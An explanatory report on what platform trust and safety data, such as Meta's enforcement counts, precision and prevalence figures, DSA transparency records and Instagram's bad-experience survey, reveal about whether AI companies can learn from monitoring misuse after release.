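# What platform trust and safety data reveals about learning from AI misuse after release

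## Platform enforcement, AI misuse monitoring and the idea of learning from release

Trust and safety is the work a company does to find, limit and report abuse of its own service. On a social platform such as Meta's Facebook or Instagram, that mostly means removing posts and closing accounts that break the platform's rules. Companies that offer AI systems to the public now do similar work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, watch for misuse. Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm or break the provider's rules, as distinct from a model misbehaving on its own.

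AI companies also expect to learn from this work. They release systems in steps, study how people use and abuse each one, and apply the lessons to later systems, a strategy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Social platforms have policed abuse for longer and have published more figures about it, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to. Their experience may therefore show how much a company can learn by watching the people who abuse its service.

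### An abusive account on Instagram

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, and the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) made the account's history public in unusual detail.

A post comes to Meta's attention when a user reports it or a classifier, a model that labels content or behaviour as likely to break a rule, flags it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, the same reviewers handle reported and flagged posts, which Meta orders by severity, speed of spread and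 likelihood of a violation. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

Platforms then train their classifiers on the reviewers' decisions, so they have a learning loop of their own. It works best on repeated content. Meta's technology can remove the same image millions of times, but near-copies are harder to judge. In Meta's example, someone changes two words in a screenshot of a false headline and makes it true. A system strict enough to catch trivial variations on the original would also delete the corrected version. Meta (2026) plans to hand more of this work to more advanced AI systems over the next few years.

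Meta's process worked quickly on some of the Instagram account's posts and failed on the worst ones. Meta soon removed a post with an anti-gay slur and another that showed an apparent sex act on public transport, and each removal earned the account a strike. Strikes expire after a year, but as they add up they lead to warnings, then restrictions, then the loss of the account. Meta restricted this account ten times, seven of those times for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped its owner from broadcasting live. Meanwhile, two posts that placed a bullseye over a journalist's face stayed up. The journalist complained to Meta employees she happened to know. When they first escalated her complaint, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her. It found the threats only after they escalated the complaint again. Meta then disabled the account and others linked to the same man. He had not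 reached the strike limit, but Meta's rules allow a ban for a single violation if it is severe enough. He continued posting on other companies' platforms, to a much smaller audience.

Users who lose an account see a notice when they try to log in, and Meta's *Disabling accounts* says the company will tell them whether they can request another review. Meta does not seem to do this consistently. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, many from people who could not appeal or never got an explanation. These comments come from people with a grievance, so they cannot show how often appeals fail.

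Very little of this case appears in the transparency report. Under the counting rules in Meta's *Content actioned*, each post that Meta acted on counts towards the total for the rule it broke, but the ban isn't counted. Apart from fake accounts on Facebook, Meta's report gives no figures on disabled accounts, and it leaves out posts that disappeared only because the account was disabled. A man's repeated abuse, his threats against a journalist and his removal therefore appear in the public figures only as some deleted posts across several categories. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable, and to separate bans for a single serious violation from bans for accumulated strikes.

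### An abusive user of an AI service

Anthropic has described a Claude user who was trying to build tools to collect leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras and to break into the cameras. The evidence was in the user's exchanges with Claude, which other users could not see or report the way Instagram followers can report a post.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out the company's six-step procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection draws on automated tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public information. An older statement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review, with people deciding borderline cases and auditing the classifiers. Users can also submit reports, which Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency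 Report* (2026) presents as the second pillar of the system, alongside proactive detection.

When a case looks serious, investigators work out what the person was doing, how they did it and, if the evidence allows, who they are. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved, and banned users can appeal. Up to this point, the process resembles Instagram's, though it involves more investigation and fewer warnings.

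The step that matters most for learning from release comes after the ban, when Anthropic's investigators turn what they found into changes to classifiers, usage policies and product safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single team that includes threat intelligence, policy, data science and engineering, which ought to help the company get from a case to a fix faster. Finally, the company may share its findings with governments, other firms and the public. The public version is a threat report, which describes selected abusive operations that a company found and stopped. The latest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm.

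Anthropic banned the user with the camera project and does not know whether they ever got the tools to work. Once the user lost access to Claude, Anthropic could no longer see what they did next.

### What the numbers measure

Companies summarise thousands of such cases in a few standard measures, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 2,000 posts on a small platform break the rules in one month. The company removes 110 posts, 100 of them correctly and 10 in error. Users reported 10 of the 100 before the company found them. People view posts 10 million times that month, and 5,000 of those views are of posts that break the rules. Eight users appeal, and six win.

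| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement count | Accounts or items the company acted on in a period | 110 |
| Precision | Of all items acted on, the share that really broke the rules | 100 of 110, or 91% |
| Proactive rate | Of the violating items acted on, the share the company found before a user reported them | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Recall | Of all violating items that exist, the share the company finds | 100 of 2,000, or 5% |
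| Prevalence | The estimated share of views, or of active accounts, that break the rules | 5,000 of 10 million, or 0.05% |
| Appeal overturn rate | Of the appeals filed, the share that reverse the company's decision | 6 of 8, or 75% |

This company could truthfully announce that nine in ten of its removals were correct and that, counting only the violations it removed, it found nine in ten before any user did. It would still have missed 19 of every 20 violations. The enforcement count, precision and proactive rate all measure only what the company caught, so none of them would change if the number of violations it missed doubled.

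Meta acknowledges the limits of these metrics. When it began publishing its proactive rate for hate speech, it had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed proactively. By 2021 the figure was over 97%, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) warned that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta's *Proactive rate* shows that the denominator is everything the company acted on, including mistakes. For the enforcement count, Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the count rises sharply because the spam was crude and plentiful. The count may fall sharply the next month even if detection has improved.

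Precision does show how often a platform punishes people who did nothing wrong. To estimate it, reviewers relabel a sample of the items the company acted on. Meta's *Precision* describes a third reviewer who decides when two disagree. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The invented platform is about as precise as Facebook, but Facebook's recall can't be inferred from that. Appeals are a poorer guide to error because the people who appeal are not a random sample. In the example, the company reversed 75% of contested removals, although only 9% of all its removals were wrong.

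Recall is what an outsider would most like to know, but it is the hardest measure to get because nobody has a list of the 2,000 violating posts. Companies can instead estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw, whether or not the company had flagged it. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) argues for counting views because content does harm by being seen, so one viral post can matter more than a thousand that nobody opens.

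Even prevalence reflects both the company's performance and events outside it. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta credits large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to events in the world.

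### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI has argued for learning from release in a series of increasingly broad statements. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed almost two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model, through an API, an interface that let them build applications on it. The company wrote that deployment had enriched its understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

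OpenAI's evidence came from ways in which the misuse of GPT-3 differed from what it had expected. The company had prepared above all for influence operations, campaigns that use deception to sway opinion. It stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, but their purposes ranged much more widely and included spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's outputs, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts which amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. Classifiers that it had developed to detect harmful content also served to filter training data, a direct route from one model's release to the next model's design. OpenAI conceded in the same post that many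 risks remained hard to measure and that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The company could not predict every way people would abuse its technology, so it regarded learning from real use as a critical part of making systems safer over time. This method depends on controlling access. OpenAI can monitor and act on misuse because people reach its most capable models through its own services and API. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor use in this way, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them. OpenAI did not present release as a substitute for testing. It had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it, and said that future systems might need longer.

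The 2025 statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, ties the strategy to a theory of how AI will develop. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it once expected to arrive in a discontinuous jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If so, today's systems offer little direct experience of AGI, and it makes sense to practise by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. It now sees AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and in OpenAI's words "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company still held this view in July 2026, when it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon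 models* that trouble with an internal model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

OpenAI also argues that releasing models in steps gives society time to adapt and gets the benefits to people sooner. Both reasons could hold even if the company learned nothing from monitoring. Data on enforcement and abuse are relevant to the narrower claim that monitoring misuse of one model makes the next one safer.

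### Four conditions

That narrower claim is true only if four conditions hold, and each has to be checked against the evidence from platforms and AI companies.

A company can learn from misuse only if it detects it, so it learns nothing from a person whom no classifier flags and nobody reports. The misuse that surprised OpenAI in 2022 all came from people it had caught, and the company itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

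It also has to measure misuse well enough to guide action. A single investigation can prove that a form of abuse exists and show how it works, but not whether it is common or whether last month's safeguard made it rarer. Answering those questions requires something like recall or prevalence, since a rising enforcement count is equally consistent with better detection and worse abuse.

Fixes have to arrive faster than offenders adapt. Meta writes in *How technology detects violations*, "People will keep trying to evade our technology," and there is no obvious reason to expect chatbot users to try less. If a banned user can return within the hour under a new name, or rephrase a request until the updated classifier misses it, the company has learned about a method that is already out of date.

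Finally, learning from release works only if people can bear the harm done while the company learns. Spam for a useless pill does little harm. But the journalist in the Instagram case had to take security measures that restricted her work and private life, and other kinds of misuse could do irreversible damage the first time they succeed. OpenAI foresees models whose risks may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and suggests that it might then test in secure settings, admit only trusted users, or release tools made by the AI instead of the AI itself. Keeping the harm bearable depends heavily on progress being continuous. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the worst thing a person can do with it should be only a little worse than what the company has already dealt with.

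## Enforcement counts in platform transparency reports

Platforms mostly describe their work against abuse in enforcement counts, such as the number of posts they removed or accounts they closed in a quarter. These counts don't reliably show whether a company is learning from the abuse it sees. A company that learns should catch more abuse or attract less, but a count can rise for at least five reasons, only one of which is that the company has become better at finding abuse.

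The small platform in the earlier example removed 110 posts in a month when 2,000 posts broke its rules. Its count depends on three other quantities:

count = violating items × recall ÷ precision

In this example, the count is 2,000 × 5% ÷ 91%, or 110. It would double if twice as many people posted abuse and the company caught the same share of it. It would also double if the amount of abuse stayed the same and the company found 10% of it instead of 5%, or if the company widened its rules so that 4,000 of the month's posts broke them. A faulty classifier that deleted 120 innocent posts instead of 10 would have the same effect. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell which happened.

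A crude attack distorts precision and recall as well as the count. Suppose a spammer posts 1,000 copies of one advertisement and the company deletes them all within minutes. The count rises from 110 to 1,110, precision rises to 99%, and recall rises from 5% to 37%, although the company still misses the same 1,900 posts.

Companies also move abuse from one policy category to another. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would handle what it calls violence-inducing conspiracy networks under its policy on violence and incitement. The count for that policy could rise without any increase in incitement.

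### Facebook's fake accounts

Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the first quarter of 2019 (Youn, 2019, *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*). Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the rise to automated attacks by people trying to create many accounts at once. He estimated that 5% of monthly active accounts were fake.

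More than six years later, the counts were lower but still varied widely. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under an EU code of conduct on disinformation, Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta estimated the fake share at about 4% and then 5%, but now as a share of daily active people. This base usually leaves out fake accounts used only once a month, which the old base included, so the estimates can't show whether Facebook has proportionally fewer fakes than in 2019. They do show that the count is only loosely related to how common fakes are, since the count for early 2019 was more than three times that for the third quarter of 2025, while the estimated share was 4 to 5% in both periods. The count and the share both rose in late 2025, so the extra 400 million removals are not evidence that users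 were better protected.

Alex Schultz, in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, explained the swings in 2019, when he was the company's vice president of analytics. Facebook stops fake accounts at three points:

- **Before creation.** Facebook refuses connections from suspicious sources, sometimes whole ranges of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. It leaves these blocked attempts out of the count because it can't know how many accounts the people behind them would have created. Its estimate was millions a day.
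- **At sign-up.** Facebook looks for signs such as suspicious email addresses or a resemblance to accounts it has already removed, and disables most of the fakes it catches within minutes. It counts these accounts, but they never become active and so never enter the estimate of prevalence.
- **After sign-up.** Some accounts look harmless at first and give themselves away later. Facebook counts them when it removes them, and they add to prevalence for as long as they are active.

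Schultz gives the example of a spammer who quickly creates a million accounts from a single IP address. Facebook removes them, and the count goes up by a million even though no user ever encountered one of the accounts. If Facebook had blocked the address a day earlier, the count would not have changed. Better prevention can therefore make the published number fall. A patient attacker whose accounts survive sign-up is more dangerous but barely affects the total.

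Schultz conceded that reporting the count of fake accounts "may be a bad way to look at things" and recommended prevalence instead. Prevalence is also flawed because it includes harmless mistakes, such as a personal profile for a pet. Meta still publishes the count but now tells readers to expect it to vary because nobody can predict when attackers will create accounts.

Removal counts can also consist mostly of empty accounts when the abuse is more serious than spam. In September 2026 Meta announced that, with help from the Singapore police, it had removed more than 3.7 million accounts linked to scams that year. Digi.no's *3,7 millioner svindelkontoer er fjernet fra Facebook og Instagram* (2026) reports that about 3.6 million of them were removed in July alone, and that most of those were empty and inactive. In June Meta had removed 33,600 accounts and pages that targeted families looking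 for summer holiday deals. Removing empty accounts may well prevent later fraud, but the accounts set up to cheat families make up less than 1% of the total.

### Wrongful removals

Enforcement counts include mistaken removals as well as correct ones, and for years Meta published little about how many mistakes it made. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began an effort that year to remove less. Without a starting level, that figure doesn't show how common mistakes were. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of removals that were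 wrong therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% on Instagram but hardly changed on Facebook.

Meta presented the 2025 result in two ways: about one in ten removals was a mistake, and fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts on its services was removed by mistake. Both can be true because people publish hundreds of billions of items a quarter and Meta removes less than 1% of them. The second figure would look small for almost any moderation system that removes so little. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, cites Meta's totals for the quarter of more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than half a million a day.

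Quarterly averages can also hide short spikes in errors. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company did not say how long the period was or what it had wrongly removed. If Facebook was making about 400,000 errors a day, as in the previous quarter, each day of doubled errors would have added another 400,000 wrongful removals to the enforcement count.

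Meta says its precision measure covers "the majority" of its enforcement against content, but it doesn't give a separate figure for account bans, where a user loses far more by mistake than one post. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's automated systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals often went to more AI. Nobody outside the company can say how common this is.

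A subtler weakness is that Meta checks its own removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the people who check a sample of removals share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking. If everyone involved misreads a rule in the same way, the reviewers will count mistaken removals as correct.

### Appeals as evidence of error

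Appeals look like a more independent check because people outside the company decide whether to file them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

The overturn rate on appeal depends on who appeals as well as on how many removals were wrong, so a 30% rate does not mean that 30% of moderation decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them by mistake. One in five of the users whose posts were removed by mistake appeals, and so does one in 20 of the users whose posts broke the rules. That makes 20,000 justified appeals and 45,000 unjustified ones. If reviewers decide every case correctly, they overturn 31% of the appealed removals,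 although only 10% of all removals were wrong. If only one in 100 rule-breakers appeals, the overturn rate rises to 69% with no change in the platform's accuracy.

Platforms also reverse some decisions for reasons other than error. Meta restores some content because circumstances have changed, and it doesn't allow appeals where it sees extreme safety concerns. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under the DSA, overturned around two-thirds of the decisions on restricted goods that it was able to review, which mainly shows that such disputes are a highly selected sample. When a platform fails to send the content, the centre decides for the user by default. This happens in many cases, according to the centre's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026), and these decisions don't show whether the removal was right.

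Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, since appeals can't be used to estimate the total. If a platform reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same standard, it has conceded one mistake, and mistakes that nobody appealed can only add to the total. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3%, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. It has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7% and so has broken its promise. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for instance because the user supplied new evidence or the company restored the post out of goodwill.

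The argument applies only to platforms with many reversals. A platform with few may be accurate, or its users may have given up on appealing. The paper is also purely theoretical and includes no test on Meta's data. Still, by its logic, the EU total is more useful than the 30% rate. Unless most of those reversals were made out of goodwill or because of new evidence, platforms wrongly restricted tens of millions of posts and accounts in two years.

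### What the Digital Services Act requires

Until recently, platforms largely chose what to count. The DSA now requires online services in the EU to publish regular transparency reports. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what the reports must include, such as official orders, notices from users, the amount of content taken down, and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report every six months and describe their moderators' expertise and languages.

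The law also requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons whenever it restricts a post or an account. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out, the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the platform relied on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Online platforms send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023.

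At first each company chose its own report format. The European Commission required a common template from July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, consists of 11 machine-readable files, with separate ones for notices, actions on the company's own initiative, appeals, automation and staff. The report categories now match those in the database. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this lets readers compare volumes across platforms and check each company's report against its individual records.

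### What auditors found in the data

Researchers have made that check several times, with discouraging results. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, claimed that it had made every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared. It labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. Yet in its transparency report, X described about two million actions against accounts in 54 days, mostly for spam and platform manipulation, and said it had automated 74% of them. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of violating content automatically, but the figure in its database records was 95% for a partly overlapping period.

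Some of the trouble came from the form, which had no option for an account as the target of a decision, so platforms entered "other" and typed in a description. Platforms also left out the optional fields. None of the eight gave the language of the content, which would have helped show where moderation was weak.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from a later period, March to October 2024. Platforms still put about 41% of decisions in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service", down from 43%. X's records were as implausible as before. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 records of content that it had supposedly moderated before it was published.

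Tessa and colleagues mainly asked whether moderation changed around the European Parliament elections of June 2024, for which platforms had described special measures in their official risk assessments. They found slightly steeper growth in moderation at some platforms around the vote, but no meaningful shift in volume or speed that they could connect to it. The platforms may have done little, taken preventive steps that generate no records, or removed election material under labels too vague to identify it. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the database whether the platforms adapted, even to a risk that was known in advance and that the companies say they prepared for.

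Totals in the reports have been just as hard to interpret. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) tracked removals in Instagram's first four DSA reports. They fell from 76.3 million to 37.0 million, then 12.1 million and finally 6.8 million, and Meta did not explain why. The category figures partly explain the decline. Between the second and third reports, total removals fell by 24.9 million and spam removals alone fell by 24.4 million, while hate speech removals barely changed. The first report does not allow even this partial explanation, because 71 million of its 76 million removals were in none of the categories Instagram listed.

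The common template has not fixed these problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first harmonised reports with 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The table's two columns, which should match, show how many times each platform said it had acted on its own initiative against content or accounts that broke its terms.

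| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
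| X | none | 20.9 million |

The new figures on automated moderation are no easier to compare. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be almost perfect even when a system misses half of all violations, because it normally includes every harmless post the system correctly left alone. X reported a recall of almost 99%, and YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content. A gap that wide more likely reflects different definitions than different performance. Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA never defines accuracy and doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so their results can't be judged against one.

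### Why a flawed common format is still useful

Auditors could find these contradictions only because the law made platforms report the same work twice. The contradiction was clearest for X. Trujillo and colleagues gave its harmonised report 4.67 out of 5, tied with Meta's for the highest of the eight, but gave its database records 1, the lowest possible score. Someone who read only the report would have thought X was very transparent. According to Tessa and colleagues, X's poor transparency was also among the reasons the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023. Voluntary reports rarely give regulators such specific evidence to act on.

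The law has also led Meta to publish figures that it leaves out of its global enforcement report. Its DSA reports include account terminations on Instagram, which rose from 9.5 million in the first report to 18.5 million in the fourth. The database lists 23.7 million for the same period as the fourth report, so the number is uncertain by several million, but outsiders at least know its rough size.

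The two sources agree to within about 10% for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, so it is reasonable to follow one of these platforms over time within a single category. Comparing volumes between platforms, which the Commission advertises, is much riskier. In late 2025, Pinterest submitted about two records for every monthly user in the EU and Facebook submitted 0.7, but this difference does not show that Pinterest has nearly three times as much abuse per user.

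Detailed records occasionally reveal a company responding to a particular problem. On 11 September 2024 LinkedIn's moderation spiked. Because LinkedIn had used the specific label for harm to civic discourse or elections, Tessa and colleagues could tell that it was removing comments with election misinformation, and that people had made the decisions almost entirely by hand. But users had posted the comments in mid-July, so they had been online for several weeks before LinkedIn removed them.

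## Estimates of the abuse that platforms miss

Enforcement counts leave out the abuse a company fails to catch. Outsiders can judge how much that is from samples of what users see, surveys of what users have experienced, and internal estimates made public through leaks and lawsuits. All of these suggest that platforms miss a great deal, but they measure different things, so two of them can differ a hundredfold and both be correct.

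### Prevalence sampling

To estimate prevalence, reviewers label a random sample of views, so a post's chance of being included is proportional to how many times people have seen it. Meta compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The sample includes violating posts that nobody had found, that were still waiting for review, that a reviewer had wrongly left up, or that were removed only after people had seen them.

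Suppose reviewers label 10,000 views and find 15 violations. The estimate is 0.15%, but another sample would give a slightly different number. The standard error is

√(0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.039%

and the 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.07% to 0.23%. With samples of this size, a company couldn't tell whether a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% was real. It would have to label about 54,000 views in each period before a difference that small stood out from chance. If the sample contains no violations at all, it gives only an upper limit.

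That much human labelling is expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where violations are often rare, uses machine learning to guide the sampling and a large language model to do the labelling. In general, a company can sample suspicious items more often and give each one less weight in the average. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every view, however harmless it looks, has a known chance of selection.

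Labelling mistakes are a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose again that 15 of the 10,000 views really break the rules. Reviewers recognise 12 of them, and they also mislabel one in every 1,000 harmless views, which adds 10 false violations. Measured prevalence is then 0.22%, and nearly half of it consists of mistakes. If the company now halves the real abuse, the measured figure falls only to about 0.16%. The general formula is:

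measured prevalence = (violating share × share of violations recognised) + (harmless share × share of harmless views mislabelled)

When violations are rare, almost all content is harmless, so if reviewers mislabel even a tiny fraction of it as violating, those errors can far outnumber the real violations they identify. A larger sample doesn't help because reviewers make the same mistakes throughout it.

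Meta's published estimates have changed several times for this kind of reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) contains an early case, and its later reports contain more.

| Period | What changed | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose | Better training for the people who label samples |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, and bullying rose on Facebook | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow |
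| Q4 2025 | Nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Changes in reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Violent content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Events in the world |

Only the fall in violent content on Facebook in late 2025 reflects a change in Meta's enforcement, and Meta is the only source for that explanation. The Instagram nudity estimate rose by about half in one quarter, although Meta wrote only that it "appeared to increase". Social Media Today reported a similar measurement-related explanation for an earlier rise in the nudity figures, so measurement of this category was unsettled for much of 2025. The retrained reviewers may well be more accurate, but readers can't compare the new figures with the old ones unless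 Meta has them relabel part of an earlier sample and publishes both results.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed a fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to its use of large language models in enforcement. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same nudity. Reported prevalence would then fall more than the actual amount of nudity. Regular human checks of a random part of the sample would show whether this is happening.

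Even an accurate prevalence figure is only an average. When Facebook first estimated the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.1% in 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, calculated that this could mean up to 10 billion views a week. According to Fortune (2020), Facebook replied that the metric described overall levels and that nobody should use it to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is a fair objection to dividing the total evenly among users, but it also means the figure can't show whether a small group sees most of the hate speech.

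### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's user protection and support group until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's public statistics grossly understated what teenagers went through. His main evidence was an internal survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

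The survey's design is public because the internal report on it, by Instagram (2024), became a court exhibit. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked each user in a random sample about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. Users could answer that an issue had happened to them in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. If they reported a problem, Instagram asked follow-up questions about one of their answers, such as where on the app it had happened and what they did next. The Record puts the survey's size at about 238,000 users, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* puts it at 270,000 responses.

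*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey about Instagram in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week, 11% had been bullied, and 8% had seen content that showed or encouraged self-harm. The paper contrasts the bullying figure with Facebook's published prevalence for bullying and harassment, 0.08% of views. Instagram's own prevalence is a better comparison, and it was even lower, at 0.04–0.05% of views in the third quarter of 2022, about a year after the survey (Meta, *Q3 One Pager*, 2022).

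These figures are compatible because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of people over a week, and each person views many posts in that time. Suppose 0.045% of views are of bullying posts and these are spread evenly. Someone who sees 250 posts a week then has about an 11% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who sees 2,000 has about a 59% chance. This calculation can't predict the survey result, because real bullying is not spread evenly and being bullied is different from seeing a bullying post. It does show that a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. UPI (2023) reported that users were 100 times more likely to say they had witnessed bullying than Meta's internal statistics implied. That ratio compares people with views, so it doesn't mean that Meta missed 99% of the bullying.

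The definitions also differ. The survey asked whether anyone had insulted or disrespected the user, threatened them, damaged their reputation, contacted them inappropriately or left them out. Much of this breaks no rule. In Bejar's first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues that people reported did not violate company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to outsiders. A reviewer labeling a prevalence sample would be correct to mark such a post as permitted, even though the teenager may be right that it was bullying. Prevalence measures based on views of posts are also poorly suited to capturing abuse that happens in private. Users who had received unwanted sexual advances said that 68.6% of those advances came through direct messages.

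The survey also has weaknesses. Bejar first told Meta's leaders that 24.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, but the research team later revised this to 13%. His first figure for bullying, 21.8%, was also about twice the one that Lubin and colleagues cite. Age was the last question, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it, so the results for teenagers exclude those who quit earlier. The question about unwanted advances did not define them.

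The survey's most quoted result, that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the issues they were asked about in the past week, is its least informative about abuse. The 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements, having the app crash, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. Bejar testified that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported the content and that only 2% of those got it taken down, or one person in 5,000. This rate shows how little of what users dislike reaches the enforcement figures, but it is not a failure rate for moderation, because many of these experiences broke no rule.

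For a company that wants to learn, the survey's most useful feature was a comparison group, because enforcement counts and prevalence trends cannot separate the effect of a safeguard from everything else that changed at the same time. Instagram surveyed both ordinary users and a "holdout" group that did not receive the changes its well-being teams made in that half-year. It chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The report named no other significant differences. If the teams had also worked on bullying or unwanted advances in those six months, their work made no difference large enough for the survey to detect.

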